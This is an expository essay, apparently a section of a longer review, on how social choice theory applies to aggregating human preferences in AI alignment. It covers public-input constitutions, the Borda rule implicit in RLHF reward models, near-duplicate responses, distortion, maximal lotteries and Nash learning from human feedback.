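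The model's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average, although they put two differently rated statements in the right order 87% of the time. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, worked out how such errors weaken the guarantee. If predictions can be off by up to one point in either direction, and generated statements get only 80% of the support they could have, a modified algorithm protects only groups of 25 or more instead of 20. It also protects them only from being assigned statements that fall more than two points short of the level they could all have had. With predictions that inaccurate, no algorithm can guarantee a smaller shortfall. Two points is a large shortfall on a seven-point scale, so accurate predictions are essential.

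*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models are weak at predicting people's preferences on contested topics, where the method would be most valuable. The abortion trial is some evidence against this, but its participants took a median of 26 minutes to describe their views. Predictions from a sentence or two would probably be worse. Boehmer and colleagues tested their system on short texts, including drug reviews, and it outperformed four simpler methods. However, they scored the results with another GPT-4o prompt instead of asking the people who had written the reviews.

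Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard that doesn't rely on predictions. Participants would vote on the generated set and on each other's statements, and they would adopt the set only if no participant's statement gave a large enough group of them grounds for complaint.

### Writing AI principles from public input

Developers have also asked the public what principles an AI system should follow. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked priorities for AI safety in June 2023, and OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on answers from the public.

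The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had already heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 principles through a version of Polis and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, then ranked the remaining 275 by *group-aware consensus*. Polis sorts participants into groups who vote alike, here two, and a principle's score is the share of the first group who agree with it multiplied by the share of the second who do.

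The researchers chose this rule to protect smaller groups from the majority. Suppose 95% of the 60 people and 25% of the 40 agree with one principle, while 60% of each group agree with another. The first has more support overall, 67% against 60%, but the second scores higher, 0.36 against 0.24.

The process protects each group more than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Every principle in the final constitution scored at least 0.723, so at least 72% of each group must have agreed with it. But the rule doesn't give proportional representation. If the 60 approve only a's and the 40 approve only b's, every statement scores zero. The rule favors statements that all groups support and leaves out whatever divides them. It also offers no special protection to a minority too small or scattered for Polis to identify as a group.

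The researchers set the cut-off at 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which made training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process provides no formal guarantees, and suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election with several winners. This would allow proportional rules, but a model has to follow all its principles at once, so a selection of two a's and one b that summarizes a debate well might be incoherent as instructions.

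The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias across nine categories than the one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively instead of refusing. These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely the model follows what the public asked for.

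OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

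OpenAI didn't name a voting rule for combining the rankings. Researchers and a language model proposed changes to the document based on the disagreements, and internal reviewers adopted some and deferred or rejected others. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't checked the final proposals with participants, and didn't report any measured effect on a trained model. The survey was closer to a consultation than a vote, since the company decided which disagreements mattered. In a follow-up post, OpenAI reported that participants had also rated possible criteria for a response from −10 to 10. People have an incentive to exaggerate such ratings, as they do with other free scores.

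In 2026, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* used the existing PRISM ratings but weighted the raters to better resemble US adults. GPT-5.2 judged the resulting models against Huang and colleagues' public constitution. The best model trained this way ranked above one trained on all the ratings under each of five methods for combining the judgments, including Borda and Kemeny. Here, the choice of raters mattered more than the choice among those methods.

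*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that a constitution records lasting disagreements instead of omitting them. So far the proposal has been tested only in simulations, and a developer would still have to decide how a model should act on a contested provision.

### Several answers, mixtures and personalization

The assistant can respond to such disagreements in several ways. If the 60 want a and the 40 want b, users might see the following:

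| Approach | What users see |
|---|---|
| One winner | Everyone sees a |
| Several answers | Everyone sees both, with more space for a |
| Mixture | Any user sees a 60% of the time and b 40% |
| Maximum equal approval | Everyone sees one answer that both sides consider fair |
| Personalization | The 60 see a, and the 40 see b |

Showing several answers is the most informative, but it makes replies longer and leaves users to choose between them. Generating the answers can also be slow. Boehmer and colleagues' system took 31 to 65 minutes to produce each set, so a developer would have to prepare answers to common questions in advance.

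A mixture represents people across many conversations. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for building a mixture, which four of its authors published in 2025. The developer trains several reward models and requires them to be *pairwise calibrated*, meaning that for any two responses, the share of models that score the first higher must match the share of people who prefer it. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) reports that a small number of reward models can come close to this, and that the developer doesn't need to know who made which comparison or to sort people into groups.

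This is convenient, but comparisons of pairs don't reveal how many people rank each response first. In the original example, 40 people rank the responses A, B, C, another 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A. Reward models in those proportions are calibrated, and if each always gives its favourite response, A appears 40% of the time. But the following proportions match every pair equally well:

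| Ranking | Share of reward models |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5% |
| B, A, C | 35% |
| B, C, A | 25% |
| C, A, B | 35% |

In both cases, 40% prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 40% prefer A to C. But with the second set, A appears only 5% of the time and B appears 60%. A developer who wants to represent people's first choices in proportion therefore has to ask people what their first choices are. Mixtures are useful to people who want a variety of ideas for a story, but someone who asks a moral question once gets whichever view comes up.

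Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes *maximum equal approval* for controversial topics. By this standard, the best answer is one that the same percentage of people on every side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. Stray rejects the simpler idea of training an assistant to have no effect on people's opinions, because such an assistant would have to hide good arguments that might change someone's mind.

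His question is easier to agree on than the one Huang and colleagues asked, because people who reject each other's principles may still agree that an answer describes both fairly. But requiring exactly equal approval can lead to an answer that fewer people on each side approve of. If one answer satisfies 70% of each side and another satisfies 90% of one side and 75% of the other, strict equality favours the first. Maximizing the lowest approval rate among the sides seems better, and it fits Stray's description of the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. Someone also has to decide what counts as a side, because a side with 5% of the population has as much influence as one with 95%.

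Personalization gives each user the answer they like best. A developer can estimate a user's preferences from a handful of comparisons by relating them to other users' comparisons. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization may narrow what people learn and reinforce their existing views. The 40 might never see the case for a, whereas an answer that showed both views would give them a chance to reconsider.

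### When proportionality is the wrong aim

Some decisions allow only one outcome. If 30% of people want the assistant to help with requests for dangerous chemicals, complying 30% of the time would be close to always complying, because anyone who asked five times would have an 83% chance of getting help. The group has to choose one policy here and apply it consistently. A group that faces many separate decisions can still apply proportionality across them, for example by giving people who lost earlier votes more weight in later ones.

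Proportional rules also apply regardless of what a statement says. If the assistant shows five statements, any 20 of the 100 people who agree on a statement have a claim to its inclusion, even if it is racist or factually wrong. Huang and colleagues removed hateful submissions before anyone could vote for them, so they excluded those views by their own judgment rather than through the aggregation rule. A language model that writes the statements might exclude views less openly, by never generating them or by predicting too little support for them.

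Whether excluding a view is justified depends partly on what the statements are for. A summary of public opinion that left out a view held by a fifth of the public would be inaccurate, however objectionable the view. An assistant answering a medical question has no such reason to devote a fifth of its answer to a mistaken view that a fifth of the public holds.

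## How language-model training aggregates human feedback

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons. This applies an aggregation rule, even if the raters are honest and representative, and even though nobody votes on whether the assistant should give one answer or several. We can find this rule by working out which scores would result if the developer had unlimited comparisons and a reward model that could give each response any score.

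### The voting rule inside a reward model

Standard reward models use the *Bradley–Terry* formula. If responses x and y have scores r(x) and r(y), the predicted probability that a rater prefers x is

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Whenever a rater prefers x to y, the developer adds a loss of

log(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

which is large if x scores well below y. The fitted scores are the ones with the smallest total loss.

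Let P(x, y) be the share of people who prefer x to y, and suppose raters compare all pairs equally often. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(x) must leave the total loss unchanged. Differentiating the loss shows that, for every response x,

the sum over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = the sum over y of P(x, y).

The model may therefore mispredict individual pairs, but its predictions for each response must add up to the correct total. If we count a response as winning half its comparisons with itself, every response faces the same opponents, so a response with a higher reward has a higher sum on the left. The sum on the right is the response's Borda score, apart from a constant and a change of units, so the reward model ranks responses by Borda score.

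For the 100 people, the scores are about 0.61 for B, 0.20 for C and 0 for A:

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 60% | 65% |
| B against C | 65% | 60% |
| C against A | 60% | 55% |

Every prediction is wrong by 5 points, but B's average is 62.5% in both columns. Halpern and colleagues trace this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on rating players in tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later applied it to RLHF.

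The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. Ideally, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(s × score), where s sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the original model gives A, B and C equally often, B appears 45% of the time when s is 1 and 98% of the time when s is 10. A response with a modest lead in the reward model can therefore become almost the only one the language model gives.

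Many developers first replace the raters' answers on each pair with the majority's answer, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a unanimous preference. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. For the 100 people, the ranking is again B, C, A. But in the group where 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A, the majority labels put A first, whereas the original comparisons put B first.

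*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern with colours. Three people rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue, so RLHF favours red although most people put blue first. This is a serious objection to RLHF if the assistant should follow majorities. Someone who wants an answer that few people dislike may prefer red, but critics of the Borda count complain that it favours bland options.

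### Near-duplicate responses

As with the Borda count, adding near-copies of an alternative can change a reward model's ranking, even if the copies are no worse than the original. In the group of 60 and 40, B wins an average of 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. Now suppose the pool contains four wordings of A that everyone considers equally good. Each wording wins half its comparisons with the other three and 60% of those with B and C, for an average of 54%. B wins 40% against each wording of A and 100% against C, for an average of 52%. The wordings of A now score highest, although nobody's preferences have changed.

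In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response very similar to an existing one hardly changes any score. They prove that standard reward fitting lacks this property.

Their remedy is to give less weight to responses that have many similar ones in the data. The developer represents responses as points in a space, with similar responses close together. Each response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the weights of the two responses compared. In one of their examples, three responses are at corners of a square and have weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. If a near-copy of the third is added, it takes most of its weight from the third, so the two have 42% between them and the others still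 have 34% and 24%.

Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest standard score from romance to art, but hardly affected the weighted scores. The test used only one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers don't claim to know how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice. The remedy also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Two replies that differ only by the word "not" might be close together in the space, although raters would judge them very differently.

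### When a reward model overrules everyone

If everyone prefers x to y, x has the higher Borda score, so an unrestricted reward model satisfies the Pareto condition. Real reward models calculate scores from features of a response, so changing one score also changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied models that calculate a score by adding up weighted features. They proved that training such a model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with many similar losses, can lead it to score y above x even if every rater prefers x.

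*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example of what goes wrong. In everyday terms, a rater values each unit of caution at 1 point and each unit of detail at half a point. Reply X is as cautious as Y and has one more unit of detail. Reply Z has 0.01 units more caution than Y and 0.01 units less detail. The rater therefore ranks them X, Z, Y.

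If the developer limits the overall size of the model's weights, the model reduces its loss most by putting nearly all the weight on detail, because X differs from the other two replies far more than they differ from each other. Z then scores below Y, even though the rater prefers Z. With several raters, the developer doesn't have to impose a limit, because large weights increase the loss whenever raters disagree.

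A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the same failure can occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. In their polynomial example, two groups of raters disagree about every pair of responses except one neighbouring pair. The scores that best fit all the disputed pairs give a lower score to the response in that neighbouring pair that both groups prefer.

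This failure may matter little with thousands of raters, who will rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when a developer treats a few written principles as the voters. A reply could then be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

Researchers have proposed three kinds of repair:

- Change the rule. Ge and colleagues fill the ranking from the top in Copeland order, skipping any response that the model can't place there without violating the Pareto condition. This works if each rater's own ranking fits the features.
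- Change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy recover the Pareto condition for weighted sums if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the differences are equally large. The result can still contradict a consistent majority ranking.
- Allow exceptions. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction to each response's score and find the smallest total correction that satisfies both the Pareto condition and the majority's ranking.

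The size of the correction shows how badly the features fit people's preferences. If three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a weighted score can produce only two of the six possible rankings, because the response with value 1 always ranks second. More generally, a weighted score can't produce most rankings when the number of responses exceeds the number of features by more than one. The corrections can't help with responses that nobody has rated, so Nasipuri and colleagues propose a second method meant to keep the weighted sum itself accurate.

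### What comparisons leave out about welfare

RLHF can also produce much less welfare than is possible, because rankings don't record how much people gain or lose. Raters' inconsistency gives some indication of this, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which response is best.

In this model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that a person prefers x to y is σ(β × the difference in utility). A larger β means fewer mistakes. We can see the problem in an example where β is 5 and one of many responses is special. Twenty of 100 people get a utility of 1 from the special response and 0 from the rest. The other 80 get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the rest.

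The 20 choose the special response 99% of the time and the 80 choose it 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent among the other responses, so comparisons between them also split 50–50. The pooled data therefore provide no useful evidence of which response is special, although it produces 20 units of welfare and each of the others produces 8.

*Distortion* measures this kind of loss. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility under the method in question, in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

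(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. If RLHF may move as far as it likes from the original model, its distortion is at most the square of this number, or about 6.4. For large β, it is at least roughly β, twice the unavoidable minimum.

Requiring the new model to stay close to the original can make RLHF much worse. In an example with three responses and β still at 5, three of 100 people get 1 unit of welfare from b and nothing from a or c. The other 97 get 1 unit from c, 0.2 from a and nothing from b. Raters prefer a to b 71% of the time, and a produces 19.4 units of welfare against 3 for b. But they prefer b to c 3.6% of the time, and a to c only 3.2% of the time. If c is 150 times as common in the comparison data as either a or b, comparisons with c largely determine the fitted scores, and b scores higher than a.

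This does no harm if the assistant can give c. But if the original model almost never produces c, and training can't change the model much, the only options left are a and b, and RLHF favors b. Such cases make RLHF's worst-case distortion grow exponentially with β. They depend on a large mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the model usually produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the two match.

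Asking each rater for two comparisons can help. In the example with the special response, if each rater compares it with two others and errors are independent, it wins both comparisons about 31% of the time, because the same 20 people keep choosing it. An ordinary response compared with two other ordinary ones wins both only 25% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some conditions on people's preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to determine how common each kind of preference is. A developer could then maximize the total or protect the worst off.

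However, the developer has to use the fact that both answers came from the same person. Ordinary reward fitting doesn't use this information, and Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower bound still applies to RLHF no matter how many comparisons each rater makes.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Part of the trouble is that all comparisons are reduced to one score per response. A *maximal lottery*, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed, uses the majority margins directly. It assigns a probability to each response so that, on average, no other response or mixture beats it. These probabilities are the best strategy in a game where two players each pick a response and the winner's payoff is the majority margin.

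| Group | Highest score under RLHF | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| The original 100 people | B | B |
| 60 rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A | B | A |
| 99 people in an even cycle | Three-way tie | One third each |
| 40 rank A, B, C; 35 rank B, C, A; 25 rank C, A, B | B | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |

A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, as in the first two rows. In the last row, B beats C by 50 votes, A beats B by 30, and C beats A by 20. Against A, the lottery wins by 20 votes when it draws C and loses by 30 when it draws B, so its average margin is 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 against B and C.

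In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which applies this idea to language models. The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then repeatedly trains the assistant against versions of itself until no alternative policy would win more than half the comparisons against it. With a single prompt, a fixed list of responses and no penalty for departing from the original model, the result is the maximal lottery.

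Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per rater, even when the model must stay close to the original. The trained policy wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest welfare. A policy with far less welfare couldn't win that often. In the example with a, b and c, Nash learning uses the direct comparison between a and b, so it favours a.

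But low distortion doesn't protect minorities. If 51 people prefer one answer and 49 prefer another, the maximal lottery always gives the first, whereas training on Bradley–Terry scores would produce a 51–49 mixture if s is 1 and the original model gives both answers equally often. A developer can also keep several reward models, and another proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, optimizes for the worst-off group instead of following the majority. Exact copies of a response don't affect maximal lotteries, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

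### Evidence from real preferences

Researchers cannot easily tell how often majority cycles occur in real training data, because developers usually generate new responses for each comparison and ask only one person to judge them. They can instead measure how badly a single score fits people's choices. In an evenly balanced cycle of three responses, each beats the next by two to one, so a score that fit those choices would have to place each response log 2, or about 0.69, above the next. No three scores can do this, because the differences around the cycle must add up to zero.

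*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates this error from the error of treating different responses as identical. A reward model that sees only a few features may give two responses in a cycle the same score because it can't distinguish them. Adding features lets the model distinguish the responses, but it also exposes the cycle, which no single score can fit. In tests on the Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench preference datasets, adding features reduced the error from treating responses as identical and increased the error from cycles. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Some disagreement in real data therefore doesn't fit any single score, although these errors don't measure how many cycles there are.

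Nasipuri and colleagues tested their second method on real preferences from the Machine Deliberation dataset. The method produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that used the same kind of weighted sum. This shows that a developer can reduce such violations without a more complex reward model, but it does not show that people would prefer the resulting assistant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between social choice and newer methods, including Nash learning and maximal lotteries, are still at the preprint stage and not settled practice.

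### Whether Arrow's theorem rules out alignment

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra argues against aligning one model with everyone. Mishra treats raters as voters and a model's possible behaviours as alternatives, so that Arrow's and Sen's theorems apply to RLHF.

The theorems apply to a developer who collects rankings and wants a collective ranking. They show that every rule has some defect, but not that all rules are equally bad. With an unrestricted reward model, RLHF gives a complete ranking, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and one consequence is trouble with near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues' weights reduce that trouble but do not make RLHF satisfy independence. Sen's conflict arises only for some preferences.

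Conitzer and colleagues see Arrow's theorem as the start of social choice theory and want developers to use the work that followed, including methods for combining approvals, grades, probabilities and judgments. Mishra recommends training smaller models for groups of similar users, which reduces disagreement but leaves the same problem on a smaller scale within each group. The first response to the theorem seems better, since a developer who trains a shared model has to use some rule for combining feedback anyway.

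Dai and Fleisig's *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) adds that differences between the two settings affect how the theorems carry over. Voters in Arrow's theorem rank every alternative, whereas raters see a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the reward model has to extend their judgments to new responses, new prompts and people who never took part. This can make matters worse than Arrow's theorem suggests. Ge and colleagues showed that a trained reward model may violate the Pareto condition, which every standard voting rule satisfies.

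RLHF's practical success needs explaining if it has all these faults. According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF elects Condorcet winners and follows consistent majority rankings if only one person judges each pair of responses. The Borda and Copeland rules then agree, because each response wins either all or none of its comparisons with a given opponent.

However, the "majority" for each pair in this result is one person's judgment. If a different randomly chosen member of the 100 judged each pair, B would win both its comparisons only 39% of the time, and the three answers would form a cycle 24% of the time. The result therefore guarantees that the model follows its labels, but those labels may not match what most people want.

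A simpler explanation is that RLHF has done well on tasks where raters largely agree, as Halpern and colleagues point out. If nearly everyone prefers a correct summary to an incorrect one, Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries will all choose the correct one. Success on such tasks is weak evidence that RLHF can settle whether an assistant should tell people that eating meat is wrong.
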